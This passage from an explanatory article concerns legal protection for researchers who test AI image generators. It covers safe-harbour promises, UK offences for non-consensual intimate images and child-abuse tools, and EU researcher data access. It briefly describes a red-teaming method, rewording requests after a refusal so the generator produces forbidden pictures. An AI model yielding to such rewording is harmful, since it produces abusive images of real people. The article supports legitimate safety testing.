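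The EU's new ban gives companies a legal reason to improve. It requires them to correct reported misuse, so a company that rejects a report as out of scope may later have to explain that decision to a regulator.

### Legal protection for testers

Testers ask for forbidden pictures and reword requests after a refusal, as abusers do, and keep the results as evidence. Most companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a tester could lose an account or be sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but a smaller group might not have been able to afford the defence.

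Software companies often promise not to sue security researchers who follow certain rules. Companies that run image generators could similarly agree not to suspend or sue testers who register an account, use photos of consenting adults, limit the number of pictures and report failures privately before publishing. This would protect careful researchers without giving abusers an easy excuse, since posting a fake of a stranger would break several of these rules.

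But a company's promise can't override criminal law. In England and Wales, a tester who asks for an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent could now commit an offence, whatever the purpose. The Reuters reporters avoided this problem by using photos of themselves and each other, which is a good model for other testers.

Nobody can use that method for images of children, because a child can't consent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or possess a tool designed to produce child abuse images. It has defences for people investigating or preventing crime, for the security services, and for Ofcom and those who assist it. The government can also authorise other organisations to possess such tools for testing, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Requiring approval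 makes sense for material this harmful, but it lets ministers choose who may check the companies' work.

Testers also need information they can't get by sending prompts, such as how many forbidden requests a product receives. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to request data doesn't protect someone who sends test prompts to a generator, and it doesn't apply to smaller image services.
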